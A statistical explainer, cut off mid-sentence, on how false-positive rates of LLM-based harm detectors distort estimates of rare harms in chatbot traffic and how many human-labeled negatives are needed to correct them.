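# How many human labels it takes to measure a harm detector's false-positive rate

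## Why does the false-positive rate decide how well rare harm can be measured?

A harm detector is an automatic classifier, now usually a language model with written instructions, that reads conversations and flags those that appear to contain a particular harm, such as a user planning suicide or an AI assistant confirming a delusion. AI companies run detectors over large samples of traffic because human reviewers could read only a small fraction of it. They use the flags to estimate the harm's prevalence, which is the share of all conversations that truly contain it. The published figures are small. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of messages were 0.05% for suicidal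 ideation or intent and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares of users to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, out of 800 million.

The reliability of these figures depends on how often the detector is wrong, but OpenAI's post includes neither a false-positive rate nor the number of human labels behind the estimates. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a lot.

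In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rate conversations from a sample of 1.5 million that users held with Claude during a week in December 2025. The model rated 0.076% of them as having severe "reality distortion potential", which covers an assistant confirming delusional beliefs or supplying fabricated information. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate, severe), so this measure counts a moderate conversation rated severe as agreement, even though such errors would inflate the severe count. A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a forum post about the study, guessed that a careful human would misread more than 0.1% of benign conversations as deeply manipulative.

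The confidence intervals in Sharma and colleagues' study don't account for false positives. The study gives a rate of 0.048% for conversations in which the distortion seemed to have taken hold, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. Counting 720 conversations in 1.5 million and assuming that every rating is right gives an interval about that wide. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless conversations, false positives would make up 0.010 percentage points of the 0.048%, nearly three times the interval's half-width.

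Some newer rates are lower still. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehavior by OpenAI's models rather than distress in users. In GPT-5.4 traffic from March 2026, their language-model graders flagged disallowed sexual content in 110.2 of every 100,000 assistant turns and unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7. These are raw grader frequencies, and the researchers describe the graders as validated but possibly imperfect. One false alarm in every 27,000 harmless turns would be enough to produce the entire self-harm rate.

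### One million conversations

A confusion matrix sorts the items a detector classifies into four cells. A harmful item is a true positive if the detector flags it and a false negative if it doesn't. A harmless item is a false positive (a false alarm) if flagged and a true negative if not.

Four rates follow from these counts:

- Recall, $r$, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. Epidemiologists call it sensitivity.
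- The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless items that it flags, or one minus what epidemiologists call specificity.
- The flag rate, $p$, is the share of all items that it flags.
- The positive predictive value, $v$, is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful.

Suppose the true prevalence, $\theta$, is 0.1% and the detector catches 90% of the harm. The table gives the counts per million conversations for false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%.

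| Per million conversations | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful, not flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless, flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 989,010 | 998,001 |
| All flagged | 10,890 | 1,899 |
| Flag rate $p$ | 1.089% | 0.190% |
| Positive predictive value $v$ | 8.3% | 47.4% |

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate classifies 99% of these conversations correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would get 99.9% right. Eleven out of twelve of the first detector's flags are false, and cutting $f$ by a factor of ten still leaves slightly more false alarms than correct flags. This happens because the false-positive rate is a percentage of the 999,000 harmless conversations, while recall is a percentage of the 1,000 harmful ones. With this prevalence and recall, false alarms outnumber correct flags once $f$ passes 0.09%.

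### How far the raw flag rate is off

The flagged items consist of the harmful ones that the detector catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

Subtracting $\theta$ from both sides and dividing by it gives the relative error that one makes by reporting the flag rate as if it were the prevalence:

$$\frac{p-\theta}{\theta} = \frac{f}{\theta} - (1 - r + f).$$

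Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this identity at Pinterest, where language models label a daily sample of content to estimate what share of views goes to material that breaks the platform's rules. They point out that missed harm can lower the estimate by at most the fraction $1-r$, however rare the harm is, so a detector that misses half of all cases loses half the count. The false-alarm term $f/\theta$ has no upper limit and becomes ten times larger each time the harm becomes ten times rarer.

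In the running example with $f$ = 1%, false positives add $f/\theta$ = 10 times the true prevalence to the raw flag rate, and missed cases subtract about 0.1 times, so the raw flag rate is almost eleven times the true prevalence. With $f$ = 0.1%, it is still 90% too high.

False positives and missed harms cancel out when the prevalence is $f/(1-r+f)$, and below that the flag rate overstates the harm. This threshold is about 9% for the 1% detector and about 1% for the 0.1% detector. Harms that occur in one conversation in a thousand have a prevalence far below both.

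False alarms cancel out when we compare a harm's rate across two periods or two models, but only if $f$ is the same for both. With $f$ = 1%, a doubling of the harm from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the flag rate from 1.089% to 1.178%. A rise in $f$ from 1% to 1.09% would raise the flag rate by nearly the same amount with no change in the harm. According to *GPT-5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for that model, OpenAI suggested that differing false-positive rates might account for some of the changes it had measured in the model's misbehavior.

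Another reason to tolerate false positives is that they may still be close to real violations. Dobi and colleagues report that specialists who review them typically find material near the policy line, so an inflated series still tracks something users would rather not see. They still count these items as errors because the metric has to match the written policy. That seems right, especially for a figure that people will multiply by 800 million users.

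Pinterest publishes the uncorrected rate internally while $f$ is small, and its rule of thumb is to start correcting once the estimated $f$ reaches about a tenth of that rate. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, this rule would allow the uncorrected rate only if the detector flagged fewer than about one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

### The correction

The equation for the flag rate also works in the other direction. Rewriting it as $p = f + (r-f)\theta$ and solving for the prevalence gives

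$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

The numerator removes the flags that the detector would raise if every conversation were harmless. Dividing by $J = r - f$, known as Youden's index, scales up the remainder to account for missed cases. For the 1% detector, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.1%, the true prevalence. The formula needs a detector that flags harmful conversations more often than harmless ones. If $r$ equals $f$, the flags carry no information about the harm and the divisor is zero.

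Researchers have arrived at this formula more than once. Epidemiologists usually credit Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate disease prevalence from screening-test results. In machine learning, Forman's papers of 2005 and 2008 presented it as the "adjusted count", which corrects the number of items a classifier flags for the classifier's error rates. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed black-box shift estimation, which handles any number of classes and needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs. They note that they learned of Forman's work, and of a 1966 epidemiological precursor by Buck and colleagues, only after submitting their paper.

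Black-box shift estimation looks different because it uses matrices. With two classes, its central equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix} p \\ 1-p \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} r & f \\ 1-r & 1-f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta \\ 1-\theta \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row is the flag-rate equation again. The determinant of the matrix is $r(1-f) - f(1-r) = r - f$, so the requirement of Lipton and colleagues that the matrix be invertible amounts to $r \neq f$. Inverting it gives

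$$\theta = \frac{(1-f)p - f(1-p)}{r-f} = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

(Their estimator first computes the ratio of each class's new share to its share in the labeled data, then multiplies by the labeled share, which cancels.) *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Its formula uses sensitivity and specificity, and replacing specificity with $1-f$ gives the version above. So with two classes, these methods differ only in name, and "confusion-matrix correction" covers them all.

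The methods also assume that $f$ and $r$ are the same on deployment traffic as on the validation set, the items that humans have labeled and the detector has also classified. Lipton and colleagues state a condition that permits this, called label shift, in which the proportions of harmful and harmless items may change but the items within each class look the same as before. Since the detector sees only the item, it then flags the same fraction of each class as it did in validation. In their example, many more patients have pneumonia during an epidemic, but the disease has the same effect on a chest X-ray.

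The assumption is less safe for harm in conversations, because harmless conversations vary widely. A detector will almost never flag a debugging session, but it may fairly often flag a long talk about a failing marriage. Sharma and colleagues found that software development made up about 40% of the traffic they studied, and that moderate or severe disempowerment potential was below 1% there, compared with about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle. A validation set with too many coding sessions among its negatives would probably yield an $f$ that is too low for the traffic as a whole. Dobi and colleagues guard against this by drawing validation items from the same probability sample as the items they measure and weighting them in the same way. Even then, the measured $f$ holds only while the traffic stays similar.

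### How closely one must know f

The correction removes the bias completely if $f$ and $r$ are right. Suppose the published Claude figure of 0.076% is a raw flag rate and recall is 90%. Then $f$ cannot be much above 0.076%, because false alarms alone would exceed the total number of flags, so this pipeline must have a far lower false-positive rate than a detector with $f$ = 1%. Even within that limit, the corrected prevalence varies widely with $f$. It is 0.084% if $f$ is zero, but 0.029% if $f$ is 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000.

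The general rule comes from differentiating the correction with respect to $f$. An error $\Delta f$ in the false-positive rate moves the estimated prevalence by approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1-\theta}{r-f}\,\Delta f.$$

For a rare harm and a decent detector, the factor in front is slightly more than 1 in size, so an error in $f$ shifts the tiny prevalence estimate by about the same number of percentage points. In the running example, the factor is 1.12, so an error of 0.1 percentage points in $f$ moves the estimate by 0.11 points, which is more than the whole prevalence. If the true false-positive rate is 1% but we assume 0.9%, we get a prevalence of 0.21%, over twice the true value. If we assume 1.1%, we get −0.01%, which is impossible.

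An error in recall affects the estimate far less than an error in the false-positive rate. Assuming recall is 80% when it is really 90% is a mistake a hundred times larger, but it changes the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.113%.

Keeping the error from this source within a tenth of the prevalence requires knowing $f$ to within about 0.009 percentage points. For the 1% detector, that means telling 1% apart from 1.01%. The tolerance in percentage points is practically the same for the 0.1% detector, but it is 9% of $f$ instead of 0.9%, which is much easier to achieve. Only labeled negatives, items that human reviewers have found harmless, provide information about $f$, so Dobi and colleagues size their validation budgets by the number of negatives.

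## How does error in the validation set reach the prevalence estimate?

In practice nobody knows $f$ and $r$. A team estimates them by running the detector on a validation set of $m_0$ labeled negatives and $m_1$ labeled positives. The share of negatives that the detector flags is the estimate $\hat f$, and the share of positives that it flags is $\hat r$. The flag rate is an estimate as well, since it comes from a finite number $n$ of unlabeled deployment conversations. Putting all three into the correction gives

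$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - \hat f}{\hat r - \hat f}.$$

The delta method is the usual way to work out the error in $\hat\theta$. It replaces a curved formula with a straight line near the true values, then adds up the variances.

### The variance formula

The first step is to extend the earlier derivative for $f$ to all three inputs:

$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial p} = \frac{1}{J}, \qquad \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial f} = -\frac{r-p}{J^2} = -\frac{1-\theta}{J}, \qquad \frac{\partial\theta}{\partial r} = -\frac{p-f}{J^2} = -\frac{\theta}{J}.$$

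(The simplifications use $p = f + J\theta$, from which $p - f = J\theta$ and $r - p = J(1-\theta)$.)

Next come the variances of the inputs. Each is a share of flagged items in a sample, and a share $x$ estimated from $N$ independent items has variance $x(1-x)/N$. If the three samples don't overlap, their errors are independent, so we can square each derivative, multiply it by the matching variance and add the results:

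$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right].$$

Rogan and Gladen published this variance together with the correction, and Lee and colleagues derive it again for language-model judges.

The flag-rate term, which has $n$ in its denominator, accounts for chance in which conversations ended up in the traffic sample. The false-positive term accounts for chance in which harmless conversations the reviewers labeled, and the recall term does the same for harmful ones. Dividing by $J^2$ makes all three terms larger when the detector separates the two classes poorly.

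The formula covers only sampling error. If a team rewrote the detector's instructions until it stopped flagging these particular negatives, $\hat f$ would be too low and the variance would not reflect the error. The formula also treats every label as independent, so ten negatives from one user's very similar conversations would look more informative than they are.

### The running example with 1,000 negatives

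Suppose the team has one million unlabeled conversations, 1,000 labeled negatives and 100 labeled positives. For the detector with $f$ = 1%, the terms in the bracket are

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{0.01089 \times 0.98911}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.011 \times 10^{-6},$$

$$(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} = \frac{0.998 \times 0.0099}{1{,}000} \approx 9.880 \times 10^{-6},$$

$$\theta^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1} = \frac{0.000001 \times 0.09}{100} \approx 0.001 \times 10^{-6}.$$

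The terms add up to $9.892 \times 10^{-6}$. Dividing by $J^2 = 0.792$ and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.353 percentage points. The harm's prevalence is 0.1%, so the relative standard error is about 350%, and a conventional 95% interval around the true value would run from −0.6% to 0.8%.

The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, that each source would cause on its own. Because variances add, the last row is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors.

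| Source of error | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (1,000,000 unlabeled items) | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| False-positive rate (1,000 negatives) | 0.353 | 0.111 |
| Recall (100 positives) | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| All three | 0.353 | 0.111 |

Nearly all the error comes from the false-positive rate. Cutting $f$ by a factor of ten reduces the standard error by only a factor of about three, because the error in $\hat f$ grows with the square root of $f$. Neither detector gives a good prevalence estimate with this validation set. Always reporting a prevalence of zero would be off by 0.1 points, which is less than the typical error in either column.

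The corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw flag rate, according to a 2003 analysis by the epidemiologist Greiner, cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026). This happens here with the 0.1% detector. Its raw rate is 0.09 points too high, and the correction removes this bias but adds a standard error of 0.11 points. The 1% detector's raw rate is off by almost a full point, so correcting it is clearly worthwhile, even with only 1,000 negatives.

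### Why recall hardly matters

Error in recall adds almost nothing to the total error in the prevalence estimate, even though the validation set measures recall much less precisely than the false-positive rate. The standard error of $\hat r$ is 3 percentage points with 100 positives, while that of $\hat f$ is 0.31 points with 1,000 negatives.

An error in recall only rescales the estimate, shifting it by an amount proportional to $\theta$. The variance it adds is therefore proportional to $\theta^2$, which is one in a million in the example. The corresponding factor for an error in $\hat f$ is $(1-\theta)^2$, which is close to 1 for any rare harm. With 10 labeled positives instead of 100, the standard error would still round to 0.35 points.

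For common harms, the recall term is instead larger than the false-positive term. At a prevalence of 30%, with the same detector and validation set, it would be about 17 times as large. The usual methods for balanced benchmarks, where both kinds of label matter, are therefore a poor guide to measuring rare harm.

The recall term shrinks less if the validation set is a random sample of traffic, as in the analysis by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. A random sample of $m$ items contains about $m\theta$ positives and $m(1-\theta)$ negatives. Substituting these counts cancels one factor in each term, and the validation part of the bracket becomes

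$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,f(1-f) + \theta\,r(1-r)}{m}.$$

Recall now contributes about 1% of this sum for the 1% detector and 8% for the 0.1% detector. Finding any positives is the more serious difficulty. A random sample of 1,100 conversations would contain one on average and none a third of the time, in which case $\hat r$ cannot be computed. A team with 100 positives has usually collected them another way, such as from user reports, and those positives may be easier to catch than typical ones. The resulting error in $\hat r$ can be much larger than 3 points, but it still only rescales the estimate.

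### More traffic removes only the flag-rate term

Running the detector on more conversations costs little, but it does little to make up for a small validation set. In the example, the standard error is 0.3534 points with one million conversations. It would be 0.372 with only 10,000 and 0.3532 with infinitely many.

When harm is rare, nearly all conversations are harmless and $p$ is close to $f$, so the numerators $p(1-p)$ and $f(1-f)$ are close too, at least for the 1% detector. The flag-rate term is then roughly $m_0/n$ times the false-positive term. Once the traffic sample is ten or twenty times larger than the set of negatives, almost all of the error comes from the labels. Lee and colleagues likewise note that, for language-model judges, the width of the interval comes to depend only on the calibration labels as the test set grows.

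Medical surveys have the same problem. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, uses a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test. In the validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 people with HIV and wrongly flagged one of only 32 people without it. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

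By the variance formula, the 32 negatives account for 80% of that variance and the 221 positives for about 0.01%. The detector wrongly flagged only one of the negatives. If it had flagged none, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if it had flagged two, the estimate would have been −1.0%.

### The error bounds for black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues proved an error bound for black-box shift estimation. Their matrix contains joint shares of the labeled data instead of rates within each class. If a share $\pi$ of the validation set is harmful, the matrix and its companion vectors are

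$$C = \begin{pmatrix} r\pi & f(1-\pi) \\ (1-r)\pi & (1-f)(1-\pi) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} \theta/\pi \\ (1-\theta)/(1-\pi) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = \begin{pmatrix} p \\ 1-p \end{pmatrix},$$

and they satisfy $Cw = q$. The entries of $w$, called importance weights, are the ratios that the method computes before it arrives at the prevalence, and their estimate is $\hat w = \hat C^{-1}\hat q$.

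Write $E_C$ for the sampling error in the matrix and $E_q$ for the error in the flag rates. To first order,

$$\hat w - w \approx C^{-1}\,(E_q - E_C\,w).$$

This is the delta method in matrix form. Validation error enters through $E_C$, and the weights multiply it. The inverse matrix then magnifies it, along with the error from traffic, by a factor of at most $1/\sigma_{\min}$. Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $C$, which is the smallest factor by which $C$ can stretch a nonzero vector.

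The theorem replaces each of these errors with a worst case. With $M$ labeled items, $n$ unlabeled items and $k$ classes, it gives

$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 \log M}{M} + \frac{k \log n}{n}\right)$$

with a probability very close to 1, provided that $M > 80 \log M / \sigma_{\min}^2$. So the bound depends on how well the classifier separates the classes, how far the class shares have shifted (through $\lVert w \rVert$), and the two sample sizes. The theorem leaves the constant $c$ open, but the proof sets it to 80, which makes it possible to try the bound on a harm at 0.1%.

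- **A random sample of traffic.** Here $\pi$ is 0.1%. Lipton and colleagues note that for a perfect classifier, $\sigma_{\min}$ equals the share of the rarest class, so it can't be much above 0.001. For the 1% detector it is 0.0009, and the theorem applies only from about 2.1 billion labels upward. A perfect detector would still need 1.7 billion.
- **1,000 negatives and 100 positives.** The smallest singular value rises to 0.08, but the theorem still requires about 142,000 labels, and the team has 1,100.
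- **5,000 negatives and 5,000 positives.** Now $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.44 and the condition holds. With unlimited traffic, the bound allows the prevalence estimate to be wrong by up to 62 percentage points. The delta method gives a standard error of 0.16 points for the same data.

The bound is therefore useless for sizing a validation set for rare harm. It is loose mostly because the proof caps the variance of the matrix errors at 1, while the variance that matters here is $f(1-f)$, or about 0.01. The singular value also measures the worst direction of error, which needn't be the one that affects the prevalence. Lipton and colleagues wanted to prove that the method converges and to show what it depends on, and the constants matter little for that purpose.

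Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, object that analysts can't turn such bounds into confidence regions from observed data, because the bounds contain unspecified constants. Even with 80 filled in for the constant, the formula depends on the true $\sigma_{\min}$ and the true weights, which are unknown. Their own method collects all the weights compatible with a separate confidence interval for each matrix entry and flag rate, without inverting the matrix.

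### What regularization and likelihood change

When the estimated matrix is close to singular, inverting it can produce wild results. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, deal with this by estimating the shift, $s = w - 1$, which is zero when the class shares haven't changed. They choose the $s$ that minimizes

$$\lVert \hat C s - \hat b \rVert + \Delta\,\lVert s \rVert, \qquad \hat b = \hat q - \hat C\mathbf{1},$$

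where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $\Delta$ is an upper limit on the likely error in $\hat C$. The first part asks for a good fit to the flag rates and the second penalizes large shifts. Their error bound needs no minimum sample size and improves on the earlier one by a factor of about $k$, which is a big gain with a hundred classes and a small one with two.

The bound still contains $1/\sigma_{\min}$, though. For a random sample of 10,000 labels, with the unstated constant set to one, the bound is hardly informative because it allows an error of about 19 times the prevalence at 95% confidence.

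In a second step, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues multiply the estimated shift by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, to protect against noisy weights when data are scarce. This introduces a bias of up to $(1-\lambda)\lVert s \rVert$. They accept the bias because they use the weights to retrain a classifier, and slightly wrong weights can be better for that than very noisy ones.

The bias from shrinkage is hard to accept when measuring rare harm. "No shift" means deployment traffic has the same share of harm as the validation set, which is 9.1% with 1,000 negatives and 100 positives. Shrinking the shift by a tenth ($\lambda$ = 0.9) would turn a perfect estimate of 0.1% into 0.1 × 9.1% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 1.0%, which is ten times the true value. Shrinkage makes more sense when the validation set is a random sample of current traffic, because it then pulls the estimate toward the share of harm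 that reviewers found in that sample.

Many detectors compute a probability before they turn it into a flag, and the likelihood approach uses that probability. Maximum likelihood label shift, which goes back to Saerens and colleagues in 2002, finds the non-negative weights that make the observed probabilities in deployment traffic most likely. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that its mean squared error was between two and ten times lower than that of the confusion-matrix methods, on simulated data and two sets of small images. Given only hard classifications, it did about as well as black-box shift estimation. The paper concludes that the advantage comes from the finer scores and that the likelihood itself adds little.

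The method needs calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that 30% of the validation items with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Garg and colleagues split the method's error into a part that shrinks as the number of deployment items grows and a part that is proportional to the miscalibration and remains however many items there are. Recalibrating reduces the second part, but it requires human labels.

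One of their examples shows how much this matters for rare harm. A classifier trained on equal shares of two classes gives only two scores, $c$ and $1-c$, and is right with probability $a$. The error in the estimated share of a class with true share $\theta$ is then

$$\left|\frac{(1-2\theta)(a-c)}{1-2c}\right|.$$

If the classifier's scores imply that it is right 99% of the time and the real figure is 98%, a harm with a true prevalence of 0.1% appears to have a prevalence of 1.1%. One percentage point of miscalibration shifts the estimate about as much as one point of error in $f$. The experiments don't test this case, because the validation classes were equally common, the rarest fixed class made up 1% of the simulated traffic, and the simulated classifier used the true probabilities.

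Chen and colleagues consider another likelihood method, which fits $\theta$, $f$ and $r$ jointly to the flags and the human labels. If the validation set is a random sample, the number of harmful items in it is evidence about the prevalence. The joint fit has a lower variance than the ordinary correction because it uses this evidence. If the counts are fixed in advance at 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, they are not evidence about the prevalence, and the joint fit returns the ordinary corrected estimate, or zero if that estimate is negative.

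Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, criticizes the regularized and likelihood methods for giving a single number with no indication of its uncertainty. Kimura proposes a Bayesian model that gives a whole distribution for the class shares and uses information about each class to help estimate similar ones. This could help a team tracking many related harms. But with only two linked classes, harmful and harmless, the prior would pull their shares toward 50% each, which is the wrong direction for a rare harm.

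### Dividing by an estimated J

The delta method treats the correction as a straight line, but $\hat f$ also appears in the divisor, which makes it slightly curved. When $\hat f$ is too high, the numerator falls and the divisor $\hat J$ shrinks, which magnifies the result. When $\hat f$ is too low, the numerator rises but a larger divisor dampens it. Underestimates are therefore a little larger than overestimates, and the average estimate is a little too low. Errors in $\hat r$ have the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues carry the expansion to second order, and in the notation used here their result is

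$$E[\hat\theta] - \theta \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[-(1-\theta)\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_1}\right].$$

For the 1% detector with 1,000 negatives and 100 positives, the bias is −0.0011 percentage points, or about 1% of the prevalence. The standard error is 300 times larger, so the bias is negligible.

The error becomes a problem when $J$ is small. Fiedler had language models grade exam answers and, for one pairing of judge and model in biology, estimated $J$ at 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the divisor $J$ could be close to zero or have the wrong sign, and neither expansion is reliable.

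Low recall alone needn't rule out a detector, however. For rare harm, the standard error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{f}/J$. A stricter version of the 1% detector that caught only 50% of the harm but flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations would have a standard error of 0.20 points, versus 0.35 for the original.

### Why the estimate can be negative

The estimate is negative whenever $\hat f$ exceeds $\hat p$, that is, when the detector flags a larger share of the labeled negatives than of all traffic. This can't happen with the true rates, but for rare harm they are so close that chance easily reverses their order in the estimates. The 1% detector has a flag rate of 1.089% and flags 10 of the 1,000 negatives on average. If it flags 7, the prevalence estimate is 0.44%. If it flags 11, the estimate is just below zero, and if it flags 13, the estimate is −0.24%. The chance that it flags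 11 or more, which makes the estimate negative, is about 42%.

The detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate flags one negative in the validation set on average. It flags none 37% of the time, which gives a prevalence estimate of 0.21%, and two or more 26% of the time, which gives an estimate below zero.

Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible estimate may indicate that the validation data don't carry over to the population under study. That's worth checking, but a result that occurs by chance in two out of five validation sets is very weak evidence of such a problem.

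Many teams would probably replace a negative estimate with zero before publishing it. This is sensible for a single figure, since zero is closer to the truth than any negative number. But it removes only low errors, which biases the average upward. With the 1% detector and 1,000 negatives, the average estimate would then be about 0.2%, twice the true prevalence. A team that wants to average several estimates should therefore keep the negative values. Averaging helps only if each estimate has its own labeled negatives, because estimates that share a validation set all contain the same error in $\hat f$.

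## How many human-labeled negatives does a given precision take?

We can turn the variance formula around and ask how many negatives a chosen precision requires. Let $\varepsilon$ be the relative standard error that a team wants, so that the standard error of the prevalence is $\varepsilon\theta$. If traffic is unlimited and recall is well known, only the false-positive term remains:

$$\varepsilon^2\theta^2 = \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{J^2 m_0}.$$

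For a rare harm $(1-\theta)^2$ is almost 1, and solving for $m_0$ gives

$$m_0 \approx \frac{f(1-f)}{\varepsilon^2\theta^2J^2}.$$

For the 1% detector and a relative standard error of 10%, this comes to

$$m_0 \approx \frac{0.0099}{0.01 \times 0.000001 \times 0.792} \approx 1{,}250{,}000.$$

At one minute per conversation, a reviewer would need about ten years of full-time work. The 0.1% detector needs about 124,000 negatives. A team that accepts a relative standard error of 25%, which gives a 95% interval of about ±50%, needs 200,000 negatives for the first detector and 20,000 for the 0.1% detector.

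### How the requirement grows as harm gets rarer

The prevalence enters the formula as $1/\theta^2$, so a harm that is half as common takes four times as many negatives. The increase is steeper than in an ordinary survey because the error here comes from harmless conversations and stays the same size however rare the harm becomes. In an ordinary survey, the sampling error shrinks with the prevalence, so halving the prevalence only about doubles the sample needed for the same relative precision.

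The table gives the number of negatives for a relative standard error of 10% and a recall of 90%.

| Prevalence $\theta$ | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,500 | 1,240 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 1.25 million | 124,000 | 12,300 |
| 0.01% | 125 million | 12.4 million | 1.23 million |

If detectors improved as the harm got rarer, so that $f$ always equaled $\theta$, the number of negatives needed would grow only tenfold for each tenfold drop in prevalence. AI companies now publish rates low enough to make the bottom row relevant. OpenAI's graders flagged unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. If the graders' recall were 90% and their false-positive rate one in 100,000, the true rate would be 3.0 per 100,000, and measuring it with a 10% standard error would take about 1.4 million negatives.

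Validation studies in other fields are far smaller because they have a different aim. For health surveys, *Validation studies for population-based intervention coverage indicators* recommends roughly 200 to 400 people with the condition of interest and as many without it, which is enough to estimate each error rate to within 5 or 6 percentage points. With 400 negatives, the standard error of the 1% detector's prevalence estimate would be more than five times the prevalence.

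A more modest goal is to show that the harm exists, with a 95% interval around the true prevalence that excludes zero. This requires a relative standard error of 51%, which takes about 48,000 negatives for the 1% detector and 4,700 for the 0.1% detector. Even with that many negatives, the lower limit would fall below zero by chance in about half of studies. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* simulated antibody surveys of 10,000 people with 100, 300 or 1,000 negative controls (samples known to lack the antibodies). More controls narrowed the intervals, especially at low prevalence.

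Improving the detector may be cheaper than labeling more negatives. The stricter version of the 1% detector from the previous section, with a recall of 50% and an $f$ of 0.1%, would need about 400,000 negatives instead of 1.25 million.

The assumption of unlimited traffic also requires more conversations at this precision. One million unlabeled conversations were enough with 1,000 negatives, but for the 1% detector, the flag rate alone would then contribute a relative standard error of 11.7%, so no number of negatives could bring the total down to 10%. With 25 million conversations and 1.25 million negatives, the total is 10.3%.

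The formula is least reliable in the top right corner of the table. A detector with $f$ = 0.01% would flag about 0.01 of 120 negatives on average, so nearly every validation set would contain no false positives. In *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes*, Zhong, Hartman and Zhang (2026) found that such sample-size formulas become unstable when events are rare and a test separates the groups very well. For clinical studies, they recommend including enough participants to expect about ten cases of the outcome. The same minimum for false positives would be $10/f$ negatives, or 100,000 at $f$ = 0.01%.

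That floor seems too strict for the middle row, where the formula gives 12,300 negatives at $f$ = 0.01% and the detector would flag one or two of them. The prevalence estimate would be 11% too high if it flagged none and 16% too low if it flagged three. These errors are tolerable, although a reliable interval is harder to compute from such small counts.

### When the detector flags none of the negatives

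If a detector flags none of 1,000 negatives, the estimate $\hat f$ is zero, and the variance formula then gives a false-positive term of zero, as if the team knew $f$ exactly. But the data are compatible with many values of $f$ above zero, and a simple calculation gives an upper limit on $f$.

If the true rate is $f$, the chance that a detector flags none of $m_0$ independent negatives is $(1-f)^{m_0}$. To find the largest $f$ that would still produce a clean set 5% of the time, we set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

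$$m_0\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $f$, $\ln(1-f) \approx -f$, so the upper 95% limit is

$$f \approx \frac{3}{m_0}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. If the detector flags none of 1,000 negatives, the upper bound on $f$ is 0.3%, three times the prevalence in the running example. Lowering that bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 negatives if the detector flags none of them, and about 47,000 if it flags one.

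The rule also sets a minimum for excellent detectors. An error of $3/m_0$ in the false-positive rate moves the prevalence by about $3/(m_0J)$. To show that false alarms inflate the estimate by less than a fraction $\delta$ of the true prevalence, a team therefore needs

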